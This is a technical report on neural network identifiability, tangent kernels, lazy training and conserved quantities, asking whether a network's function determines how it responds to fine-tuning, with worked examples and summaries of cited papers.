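The method can underestimate the functional dimension but not overestimate it, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. Reaching the maximum, however, rules out only extra ways to change the weights continuously nearby without changing the function. A separate setting of the weights elsewhere, like the pair with opposite active sides, could still compute the same function. When the input dimension stayed at 5, the share fell slightly with width. Extrapolating from this to networks thousands of units wide would be rash, but identifiable networks are clearly not the norm at depth 6.

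*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* confirms that symmetries within single layers can't account for all redundancy in ReLU networks. Some symmetries span at least three layers and involve large subnetworks. The paper claims to give a complete set of symmetries, but a few months later Grillo and Montúfar still counted an explicit description of the fibres (the sets of weights that compute the same function) as a major open problem.

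### Is "determined by the function" saying anything?

One objection to the tanh result is that nothing in its proof concerns learning. The same argument shows that the function determines the sum of the squared weights, the tangent kernel and, up to order and sign, the activation of every hidden unit. Calling the response functional may then mean only that the weights could be recovered from the function.

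The complaint gets stronger because a small part of the function is enough to determine the weights. Tanh is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and two analytic functions that agree on an open set agree everywhere. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* therefore requires agreement only on an open set of inputs. The exact outputs for x between 0 and 0.001 fix every weight up to order and sign, and hence the result of every later fine-tuning run, but nobody would say that the network's behaviour on that interval explains how it learns.

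Outputs on a small interval are not enough to identify a ReLU network, because outputs from a region without kinks determine only a single linear map. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives conditions under which outputs on a subset of the inputs are enough. Under these conditions, if one network generates the data and another predicts them with zero expected error, the two have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling, so they also agree on inputs outside the data.

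However, a network's weights can sometimes be recovered from its outputs. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that Rolnick and Kording's algorithm approximately recovers the weights of deep ReLU networks, and that another group rebuilt functionally equivalent networks by treating the task as code-breaking. For tanh networks, *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) shows that outputs at suitable sample points identify weights that satisfy a rank condition, again up to reordering and sign flips. Someone who recovered a tanh network exactly could fine-tune the copy to see how the original would respond. A copy of a ReLU network would match the original's outputs, but the scales of its weights would be a guess, so it might respond quite differently to fine-tuning.

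In these cases, one can predict the network's response from its function in practice by first recovering the weights. A more satisfying functional explanation would predict the response from some simple feature of the outputs, but identifiability theorems don't provide one.

### Near-agreement is not enough

In practice, two networks never compute exactly the same function, so the theorems would be more useful if networks with nearly equal functions also had nearly equal weights, up to the known symmetries. This property, called inverse stability, fails in general. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender proved this failure for any depth, any commonly used activation and any architecture with at least three units in the first hidden layer. In each case, there are sequences of networks whose functions shrink uniformly to zero while every weight setting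 that computes them grows without limit.

A function can stay close to zero and still require large weights. For example, three ReLU units can form a triangular spike with height 0.01 and half-width 0.0001. The output is never more than 0.01 from zero, but the sides of the spike have slope 100, which only large weights can produce. Reducing the height, and reducing the width by a larger factor, brings the function closer to zero and makes the weights larger.

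Because this network can be detected from its slopes, Elbrächter, Berner and Grohs argued for measuring the distance between functions with a Sobolev norm, which compares both slopes and values. With this norm, they proved inverse stability for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, under some conditions on the weights. In this report's terms, one should compare input Jacobians as well as outputs.

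Comparing slopes doesn't rescue tanh networks, though. Consider

f(x) = 100 tanh(1.0001x) − 100 tanh(x)

This network is irreducible, so every setting of two units that computes f has outgoing weights of size 100. Yet its output never exceeds 0.0045 in size, and its slope never exceeds 0.01. A second network with the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of zero computes exactly zero. At x = 0.77, the tangent kernel K(x,x) is about 4,000 for the first network and about 0.8 for the second, so a small gradient step there moves the first network's output roughly 5,000 times as far. The function does determine the response in both cases, but the two functions differ so slightly that any practical comparison of outputs would miss the difference.

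This limits how far the tanh theorem applies to experiments. The theorem covers networks whose outputs agree exactly. It does not guarantee that two separately trained networks will respond alike if their outputs agree only to a few decimal places, even if both networks are irreducible.

### Transformers

Much less is known about Transformers, the architecture that matters most in practice. Some of their redundancy is easy to find. For example, Kim's rescaling of attention heads also works with any invertible matrix M in place of the single factor c, as long as the matching inverse is applied on the other side of the query–key product. In the basic design, a head with 64 dimensions has 64² = 4,096 degrees of freedom of this kind, and as many again in its value and output weights. A Transformer's function therefore never determines its weights up to reordering and signs, whatever activation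 the other layers use.

Only some of this freedom affects training. If M is a rotation, the argument about P applies, so the response to plain gradient descent and isotropic noise is unchanged. Rotations in 64 dimensions account for 2,016 of the 4,096 degrees of freedom, which leaves 2,080 per product that can change the response.

Whether Transformers have further symmetries is largely open, and Grillo and Montúfar say the work of classifying them has only started. Language models also present a difficulty that the classical proofs don't face, because a language model's inputs are sequences of discrete tokens rather than points in a continuous space. There is no open set of inputs on which to look for kinks or extend the function to complex numbers, so even a complete record of the model's outputs is a list of separate values. Grillo and Montúfar also leave open what a finite set of outputs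 reveals about the weights of a ReLU network.

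## Does the tangent kernel account for the difference?

Fixing a network's function can leave thousands of degrees of freedom in its weights, but not all of them affect training. The outputs and the tangent kernel are enough to predict how one small step of gradient descent changes the function. Longer training is harder to predict because the kernel changes along the way.

### From a gradient step to a change in outputs

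Suppose the loss is a sum of terms, one for each training example (xᵢ, yᵢ). Write ℓᵢ′ for the derivative of the i-th term with respect to the output. For the squared error ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², it is simply f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size η moves the weights by

Δθ = −η Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇f(xᵢ)

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the parameter Jacobian at xᵢ. A small move Δθ changes the output at any input x by roughly the inner product of ∇f(x) and Δθ. The inner product of ∇f(x) and ∇f(xᵢ) is K(x, xᵢ), so

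Δf(x) ≈ −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) ℓᵢ′

with an error that shrinks like η². On the right-hand side, the weights matter only through the outputs and K. Two networks that agree on the training data have the same ℓᵢ′. If they also have the same kernel values K(x, xᵢ), their outputs at x move by the same amount, to first order. (This holds for plain gradient descent; rules such as natural gradient need a different formula.)

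The balanced and unbalanced units from earlier, with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), provide a check on the formula. Both output 1 at x = 1 and have target 2, so ℓ′ is −1 for both, and the formula predicts that each unit's output will rise by η times its K(1,1).

| | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| K(1,1) | 2 | 100.01 |
| Predicted rise, step size 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.0001 |
| Actual rise | 0.0201 | 1.0002 |
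| Predicted rise, step size 0.1 | 0.2 | 10.001 |
| Actual rise | 0.21 | 10.011 |

The kernel, which the function leaves open, accounts for almost the whole difference, including the overshoot.

The kernel also accounts for where training ends in the earlier network with two products, when the second pair of weights starts at (10, 0.1). At first the products grow in the ratio 2 to 100.01. If that ratio stayed fixed, they would end at 1.039 and 2.961, close to the exact end points of 1.040 and 2.960.

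### A table over pairs of inputs

K(x, x′) adds up one product of derivatives for each weight, so reordering the hidden units only reorders the terms of the sum. Flipping the signs of a tanh unit's weights changes the sign of both derivatives in a product, so the product stays the same.

For a network with one output, the kernel on 32 inputs is a table with 32 rows and 32 columns. One can compare two such tables entry by entry even if the networks have different numbers of weights. (The diagonal entries K(x,x) also set how strongly small weight noise disturbs the output.)

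### Why one kernel is not enough

The kernel depends on the weights, so it changes during training. If the balanced unit trains in very small steps until its output reaches 2, its kernel rises from 2 to 4. Under the same training, the unbalanced unit's kernel rises only from 100.01 to 100.07.

Two networks can even start with the same function and kernel and still train differently. One example uses a chain with two hidden units, f(x) = c·ReLU(b·ReLU(ax)). With positive weights it computes abc·ReLU(x), and K(1,1) is (bc)² + (ac)² + (ab)². Before training, the chains P and Q below have the same output on every input and the same kernel value on every pair of inputs. Both train on x = 1 with target 2, squared error and a step size of 0.1.

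| | Chain P | Chain Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a, b, c) | (1.414, 1.414, 0.5) | (0.644, 0.644, 2.414) |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K(1,1) | 5 | 5 |
| Output after one step | 1.544 | 1.568 |
| K(1,1) after one step | 7.02 | 8.11 |
| Output after two steps | 1.880 | 1.940 |

The first-order prediction for the first step is 1.5 for both P and Q. Their kernels differ after that step, and after two steps Q is half as far from the target as P.

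What separates the chains is how quickly the kernel changes. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, worked this out for fully connected networks. With squared error averaged over n examples and continuous-time gradient descent,

dK(x, x′)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K₃(x, x′, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The third-order kernel K₃ takes three inputs, x, x′ and x″, and gives the rate at which K(x, x′) changes when the weights move in the direction that raises the output at x″. For the chains, K₃(1,1,1) is 4abc(a² + b² + c²), which is 17 for P and about 26.6 for Q. K₃ also changes, at a rate that depends on a fourth-order kernel, and so on without end.

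Every kernel in this hierarchy is a function of inputs, so all of training can be described in terms of inputs, but only in a weak sense. The kernels' starting values all come from the weights, and Huang and Yau point out that the infinite hierarchy can't determine how the kernel changes unless one truncates it. They hold the kernel of some order fixed and solve the remaining finite system. With 1,000 training examples, even the third-order kernel has a billion entries.

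Cutting off the hierarchy works well in wide networks. Huang and Yau proved that, for smooth activations and random Gaussian starting weights, the higher-order kernels shrink as the width m grows, and the tangent kernel drifts at a rate of about 1/m. Earlier proofs had given only 1/√m, although experiments had suggested the faster rate. But guaranteeing a good approximation until the network fits its data requires very large widths. With n training examples, the width must be well above n^3.5 if the tangent kernel is held fixed, or well above n³ if K₃ is held fixed instead. For 1,000 examples, n³ is a billion units per layer, ignoring constants. In narrower networks, the guarantee covers only a shorter stretch of training.

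The drift may also be useful. Huang and Yau cite a finding that convolutional networks outperform their infinite-width kernels by 5–6%, and they think the change in the kernel is the likely reason. Calder and Lee (2026), in *Dynamics Over Landscape*, study a changing kernel in contrastive learning, without assuming infinite width. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. They prove that the data separate into clusters once the kernel meets a certain condition, but leave open why training tends to bring the kernel to that point.

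### When the kernel stays nearly fixed

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy if the network behaves throughout like its linearization. The linearization is the straight-line approximation to the network around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Its kernel never changes. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy if

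κ = ‖h − y‖ · ‖D²h‖ / ‖Dh‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here h stands for the network's outputs at the start and y for the targets, and Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small κ means that the network can reach the targets before its derivatives have changed much. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

For the two units, the distance to the target is 1, the second derivative has size 1, and the squared first derivative is K(1,1). κ is therefore ½ for the balanced unit and about 0.01 for the unbalanced one. So the function doesn't determine whether training is lazy, either.

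κ falls when the output is more sensitive to the weights, as happens with increasing width under the usual scaling. It also falls when the outputs start close to the targets. This second route is more relevant to fine-tuning, because a pretrained model can often do much of the new task already.

Lazy training, in which a network trains almost exactly like its linearization, greatly reduces accuracy when the network has to learn from scratch. Chizat and colleagues forced convolutional networks to train this way by subtracting their starting outputs and multiplying the result by 10⁷. On the CIFAR-10 images, the test accuracy of a wide VGG-11 network fell from 89.7% to 61.7%, and that of a wide ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. The linearized networks didn't fit even their training data, reaching 61% and 55% accuracy on it. Two methods that use fixed features had reached 82% and 84% on the same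 images, so linearity isn't the whole problem. Chizat and colleagues attribute the poor performance to poor conditioning, meaning that the linearized network learns in some directions far more slowly than in others. They conclude that lazy training probably isn't behind the successes of deep learning.

### Kernels and the fine-tuning of language models

A pretrained model has already learned its features, so a fixed kernel might do better there. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words. They chose 14 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 16 or 64 examples per class. For each task they computed the kernel at the pretrained weights, fitted a classifier with that kernel alone, and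 compared it with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class, for plain gradient descent, were as follows:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

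Malladi and colleagues count 12 of the 14 tasks as solvable by the kernel because it reaches at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. Elsewhere they say that it comes within 10% of fine-tuning at both data sizes on ten tasks. Similar performance doesn't show that the network trained like a kernel method, so they added two checks. The linearized network had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to stay about the same during training. Eight tasks passed consistently. Malladi and colleagues set these thresholds by hand and ask readers to look at the underlying numbers, which is good advice because a task can pass even when the linearized network misses half of the improvement.

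TREC, SNLI, QNLI, MNLI and MPQA consistently failed. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the cause is the prompts, the added text that turns each task into filling in a missing word. The prompt for TREC was only a colon. They also prove that fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel if the prompt turns the task into something that an infinitely wide pretrained model would already do perfectly. In practice, the kernel trailed fine-tuning on some tasks by 3 points with a prompt and by up to 16 without one.

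On AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, the kernel matched the accuracy of fine-tuning with Adam, but fine-tuning did not follow the kernel. According to Malladi and colleagues, this is likely because the best learning rate was too large.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the result about wide models to training that starts from pretrained weights. It proves that the kernel stays stable in wide enough networks, including Transformer decoders, the type behind most chatbots. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that in actual language models the kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its direction stays remarkably stable. The paper measures this with the cosine similarity between the kernel tables at the start and later on, which equals 1 if every entry grows by the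 same factor. The balanced unit's kernel would therefore score 1 even though it doubles. So a stable direction is good evidence about which examples influence each other, but not about how fast the model learns.

A more recent test directly measures the gap between fine-tuning and its linearization, defined as the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and added a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the pretrained weights. Using LoRA shouldn't matter much in theory, because Malladi and colleagues had proved that a large enough rank leaves the kernel nearly unchanged. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

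| λ | Gap, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA | Gap, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A stronger penalty generally brings the two models closer together, as the theory predicts, although on SST-2 the gap is smaller with no penalty than with a weak one. More importantly, a large gap remains. With no penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on SST-2 is 0.54. If that is an average per example in natural-log units, it is about the divergence between being certain of an answer and giving it a probability of 58%. The word "explains" in the paper's title seems too strong given a gap of that size.

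Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also asked whether the kernel can predict how well fine-tuning will go. They computed it on only 32 training examples and took its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A low number should mean easier training. When they compared four tasks with the same two layers fine-tuned, the condition number correctly predicted the order of the tasks by training loss and evaluation loss, but reversed one pair in the order by accuracy. However, the tasks differ in many ways besides their kernels, and within a single task the condition number was mostly not predictive. On the IMDb film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which layers were fine-tuned, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say such comparisons aren't fair when the number or type of trainable weights changes, because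 they kept another setting of the method fixed.

### One step at a time

One can avoid the assumption of a fixed kernel by recomputing it at every step. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, take this approach, and Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, develops it at length. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities π. After one step on an input x with correct token y, the log-probabilities at another input x′ change by about

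−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, which measures how far the prediction is from its target. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. K is the tangent kernel, now with an entry for every pair of tokens. A and G depend only on the model's probabilities, so the function determines them. K is the only factor that requires the weights.

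We can then ask which effects of fine-tuning need the kernel at all. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* describes a "squeezing effect" in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour one response over another. Too much of this training makes even the desired responses less likely. To see how this can happen, suppose four responses have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and K is the identity matrix, so that each logit moves independently. One step of size 1 that pushes down the last response changes the probabilities to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely response gains, while the second loses almost a third of its probability even though the step wasn't aimed at it. With such a simple kernel, the effect comes from the starting probabilities, and so from the function.

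Other effects do depend on the kernel. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* hypothesizes that a model may answer question A with facts from its training response to question B because learning one response also raises the probability of related ones. Under this hypothesis, the size of this increase depends on K between the two questions.

Practical uses of the formula involve shortcuts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies it only to the first token of a response and approximates the kernel to avoid running out of memory. Adding up many steps also requires K to be somewhat stable, and Ren shows that it is in a network that classifies handwritten digits.

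All these experiments test whether a kernel predicts how one network trains. None compares two language models with the same function and different kernels to see whether the kernels predict the difference in how they train. Kim's rescaled attention heads would suit this test, but Kim measured the first-order change in products of weights rather than in outputs after fine-tuning. The case that the kernel accounts for such differences therefore rests on the derivation, which is exact in the limit of small steps, and on small examples. Even a perfect prediction would show only that the response can be expressed in terms of inputs, not that the function determines it.

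## Can a few constants stand in for the weights?

The tangent kernel depends on the weights and changes during training. In some networks, however, the current function and a few conserved quantities determine the kernel throughout training. These quantities are numbers computed from the weights that keep their initial values under continuous-time gradient descent.

### One number for one unit

Take the unit v·ReLU(wx) again, with w positive, and train it on x = 1. Its output there is z = wv. If ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, very small gradient steps give

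dw/dt = −ℓ′v and dv/dt = −ℓ′w

Both w² and v² then change at the rate −2ℓ′wv, so their difference d = w² − v² never changes. It is 0 for the balanced unit (1, 1) and 99.99 for the unbalanced unit (10, 0.1).

The kernel K(1,1) is w² + v², and (w² + v²)² = (w² − v²)² + 4w²v². Therefore

K(1,1) = √(d² + 4z²) and dz/dt = −ℓ′√(d² + 4z²)

The weights no longer appear in the formula, so the function and d are enough to compute the whole course of training for any target and any smooth loss. The formula also covers the unit that never starts training. When z = 0, the kernel is |d|, which is 1 for the trainable setting (1, 0) and 0 for the stuck setting (0, 0).

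Steps of finite size do change d. Each step multiplies it by 1 − (ηℓ′)². For the unbalanced unit, this factor is 0.9999 on the first step when the step size is 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, the unit overshoots badly, and d falls from 99.99 to about 19 in two steps.

### Starting from the zero function

The earlier network with two products, v₁w₁ and v₂w₂, is a small diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own hidden unit and there is no ReLU. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a version that computes

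f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ²

All the weights aᵢ and bᵢ start at the same value α. Every βᵢ is then 0, so the network computes the zero function whatever α is, and no query can reveal α.

Training conserves the product aᵢbᵢ, which stays at α². The same algebra as for one unit gives aᵢ² + bᵢ² = √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴), and hence

dβᵢ/dt = −4√(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) · ∂L/∂βᵢ

If α is large, the square root is almost constant and the network trains like ordinary linear regression. With a small α, a coefficient that has already grown moves much faster than one still near zero, so the network fits the data mostly with a few large coefficients.

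This matters when there are fewer examples than inputs, because many settings of β fit the data. Large α leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squares (the L2 solution), and small α to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values (the L1 solution), which tends to contain many zeros. For example, suppose the only training input is (2, 1), with target 2. Then any β with 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 fits. The L2 solution is (0.8, 0.4) and the L1 solution is (1, 0). Solving the equation above gives βᵢ = 2α² sinh(νxᵢ), where the target determines ν.

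| Starting scale α | Function before training | β after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | (0.80, 0.40) |
| 1 | 0 | (0.80, 0.39) |
| 0.1 | 0 | (0.95, 0.10) |
| 0.01 | 0 | (0.995, 0.010) |

In general, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if training fits the data, it ends at the fit that minimizes

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(s) = 2 − √(4 + s²) + s·arcsinh(s/2)

So one can find the end point from the data and α without simulating the training. Assuming that gradient descent finds the nearest weights that fit the data gives the right end point only in the limits of very large and very small α.

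α can determine whether the network generalizes. If only r of the n true coefficients are nonzero, the L1 solution needs about r log n examples to generalize, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to n. Reaching the L1 solution can require an exponentially small α, but a polynomially small α is enough in networks with three or more layers.

The constants don't always matter this much. If the weights start at different values αcᵢ, where cᵢ varies from one input to the next, a large α leads to the fit with the smallest weighted sum of squares, Σ βᵢ²/cᵢ². In the limit of small α, every choice of cᵢ leads to the L1 solution. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), diagonal networks trained with a classification loss eventually reach the small-α kind of solution from any starting scale, because the coefficients can keep growing until 4α⁴ is negligible beside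 βᵢ². *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) adds that imbalance between the two layers pushes a network towards kernel-like training, just as a large α does.

### Balanced linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. Its function is the product W = W_N⋯W₁, the end-to-end matrix. For each pair of adjacent layers, training conserves the matrix

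W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

which plays the part of d. This is no longer one number. With 100 hidden units between the two layers, the matrix is symmetric with 100 rows and has 5,050 independent entries.

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, considered balanced networks, in which all these differences are zero. They proved that the end-to-end matrix then follows an equation that contains no other weights. For two layers, with G the gradient of the loss with respect to W and a suitable unit of time, it is

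dW/dt = −(WWᵀ)^½ G − G (WᵀW)^½

If W is a single number z, the gradient is multiplied by 2|z|, which is the one-unit formula with d = 0. With N layers, the multiplier is N|z|^(2−2/N). The equation involves the depth but not the widths, so among balanced linear networks of the same depth, the function determines the response to training with very small steps. Two such networks with the same end-to-end matrix train identically, even if one has 100 hidden units and the other a million.

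Balance is a strong assumption, but it restricts only the weights, since balanced networks can represent any linear map (*Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, 2024). According to the same notes, weights that start near zero have a small imbalance, which stays small and matters less as the weights grow. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, also pulls layers towards balance. In experiments, Arora and colleagues found that their equation described the end-to-end matrix accurately, even though the assumptions held only approximately.

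### What unequal layers do next

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, relaxed the assumption for two-layer networks to W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, so one number λ replaces the whole matrix of constants. When λ is positive, the output layer is larger. If the product W₂W₁ has a singular value s (the factor by which it stretches one direction), then W₂ and W₁ have corresponding singular values a and b, with a² − b² = λ and ab = s. These equations determine a and b, so the function and λ together determine the tangent kernel.

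The training equations have an exact solution for squared error, assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that the hidden layer is as wide as the narrower of the input and output. Near λ = 0, the network learns large singular values first, along S-shaped curves. If the input and output have equal width, it learns all of them at about the same rate when λ is very large or very negative.

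Under these assumptions, networks with different λ converge to the same function, so comparing their later behaviour directly tests whether that function determines how they learn. To test transfer, Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a small task about living things and their features. They then added a new feature and trained each network on it for a single item, with the other weights frozen. The error on the remaining items fell as λ rose.

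A calculation with two items shows why. Suppose the learned function has singular value 2 along the direction the items share and 1 along the direction that separates them. A new output, with weights starting at zero, learns to give 1 for the first item. Its output for the second item depends on how similar the hidden layer makes the two items:

| λ | New output on the untrained item |
|---|---|
| very negative | 0 |
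| −2 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| very large | 0.60 |

All five networks gave identical outputs before the new feature arrived. When λ is very negative, the large input layer keeps the items almost unrelated, so nothing carries over. When λ is large, the small input layer has adapted closely to the task and reflects the task's structure.

By contrast, when a network learns one task and then another, the final amount of forgetting, measured by its loss on the old task, depends only on the two target maps, because training ends at the same new function for every λ. The functions alone don't determine how that loss changes during training.

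Whether a network can reverse what it has learned also depends on the constants. A unit without ReLU that has to move from z = 1 to z = −1 must pass through 0, where its kernel √(d² + 4z²) equals |d|. If d = 0, the unit slows to a halt and never crosses. Dominé and colleagues proved the matrix version for networks with equal input and output dimensions. Balanced networks get stuck when a learned direction has to reverse, while those with nonzero λ can reverse it. In simulations, rounding errors let balanced networks escape, but extremely slowly.

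They also changed λ between pre-training and fine-tuning and found that larger values consistently gave faster convergence and better performance. A larger λ also makes the kernel larger, so raising the learning rate instead could probably give some of the same speedup.

### When are the dynamics closed?

These cases share a pattern, which Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, turned into a general definition. Suppose the loss depends on the weights θ only through some description z = φ(θ), such as the product of two matrices. Under continuous-time gradient descent,

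dz/dt = −M(θ)∇f(z)

where f is the loss written in terms of z, and M(θ) is the matrix of derivatives of φ times its transpose. The dynamics are closed if some function K, which may depend on the starting weights, satisfies M(θ) = K(z) throughout training. The same K must work for every smooth f, and so for every data set. For the single unit, K is √(d² + 4z²).

If the definition didn't require the same K to work for every loss, it would exclude very little. For any single run that never returns to the same z, one could record M at each moment and use that record as K.

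Conserved quantities don't guarantee closed dynamics. Consider two linear networks with inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output:

| | Network E | Network F |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 3x₁, outgoing weight 2 | √5·x₂, outgoing weight 0 |
| Hidden unit 2 | √35·x₂, outgoing weight 0 | 6x₁, outgoing weight 1 |
| Function | 6x₁ | 6x₁ |
| Outgoing minus incoming squares | −5 and −35 | −5 and −35 |
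| Kernel at (1, 0) | 13 | 37 |
| Kernel at (0, 1) | 39 | 6 |

The off-diagonal entries of the conserved matrix are zero in both networks, so E and F have the same output on every input and the same value for every conserved quantity. But a small gradient step on the input (0, 1) moves E's output 6.5 times as far as F's.

Marcotte and colleagues proved that the end-to-end matrix has closed dynamics whenever the conserved matrix is a multiple of the identity, as in the work of Dominé and colleagues. They also proved the converse for two full-rank layers with a hidden layer no wider than the larger of the input and output. The converse uses a slightly stronger definition of closed dynamics, which allows losses whose formula differs from one region to another.

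The same analysis applies to attention heads. Training conserves QQᵀ − KKᵀ, where Q and K are the query and key matrices. For a head with 64 dimensions, this matrix has 2,080 independent entries, which equals the number of degrees of freedom that can change the response to training for a given product. Even if all these entries are known, the products alone don't have closed dynamics unless the conserved matrices are multiples of the identity.

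### Paths through a ReLU network

For ReLU networks, Marcotte and colleagues use the products of weights along paths through the network, including paths that start at a bias. Rescaling doesn't change these products, and the loss depends only on them as long as no hidden unit switches on or off for a training input.

With this description, the dynamics are closed near any setting in which no weight is zero. The result covers networks of any depth, including those with skip connections. Each hidden unit has one conserved number, the sum of its squared outgoing weights minus the sum of its squared incoming weights and squared bias. Marcotte and colleagues also proved that standard layered networks with at least two units in every layer have no further independent conserved quantities of this kind, so no additional constant can complete the description for all data sets.

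The result is less of a simplification than it sounds, because the path products and the conserved numbers together locally determine every weight, and the path products already contain most of the information. In the earlier ReLU network with 11,301 weights and 200 hidden units, the path products account for 11,101 dimensions and the conserved numbers for the other 200.

Path products also contain more information than the function, because the function adds up the contributions of different paths. For example, a linear network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 5 outputs has 1,500 weights. Its path products retain 1,400 dimensions, but its function is a matrix of only 50 numbers. In ReLU networks, the gap appears whenever different arrangements of units give the same sum. The earlier pair of networks both compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), with units active on opposite sides. Their path products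 differ, and they responded differently to the same gradient step.

If a ReLU network is identifiable, its function determines its path products, up to the order of the units, and the constants provide exactly the scales that the function does not determine. In a non-identifiable network, the function and the constants together may not be enough to replace the weights.

### Random starting weights

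Marcotte and colleagues left open most cases in which the hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, takes up this case for products Z = UVᵀ of two matrices of full rank. Whenever the dynamics of Z are closed, the preprint finds, K acts on the gradient G as

√(σ²I + ZZᵀ) G + G √(σ²I + ZᵀZ)

for some constant σ. This is the one-unit formula again, with square roots of matrices in place of square roots of numbers and σ = |d|/2.

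However, the dynamics are exactly closed only if the starting weights satisfy exact equations. If the weights are drawn from any continuous random distribution, the probability of closed dynamics is zero, except when Z is a single number z. The probability is then one, because a single constant is enough for any number of hidden units. That constant is (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)² − 4z², where u and v list the incoming and outgoing weights.

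The classification is provisional. Tao's paper is a preprint dated 20 October 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Tao also discloses that AI tools helped develop the mathematical arguments and that the checks on those arguments do not amount to verification by human experts.

Even if the result is correct, it rules out less than "probability zero" suggests. Tao points out that it leaves open approximate closure, simpler descriptions for one particular loss, and closure of a larger description. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, show that one such larger description, which tracks UUᵀ and VVᵀ along with Z, always closes. For 10 inputs and 5 outputs it takes 120 numbers, however many hidden units there are. Fifty of these specify the function. The other 70 change during training, so they are not constants.

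The tangent kernel is also built from UUᵀ and VVᵀ, so in a two-layer linear network the initial function and kernel are enough to predict all later training with very small steps. They were not enough for the chains with two hidden units, which had three layers of weights.

Approximate closure looks likely for very wide linear networks. If the weights in each layer are independent with equal variance, UUᵀ and VVᵀ come close to multiples of the identity as the width grows, and Z becomes small relative to them. This limit is one of the exceptional cases in Tao's classification. Zhang and Peyré bound how fast the starting matrices converge. To bring them within a relative error ε of their limit with high probability, the width must be roughly proportional to the number of inputs plus outputs, divided by ε². For a total of 15 inputs and outputs and an error of 10%, the width must be roughly 1,500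 times an unspecified constant.

Since training with small steps preserves the constants, pre-training should leave them almost unchanged. Two wide linear networks initialized from the same distribution and trained to the same function should then respond almost identically to fine-tuning, even though their weights would be quite different.

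## Does the answer change with the training rule?

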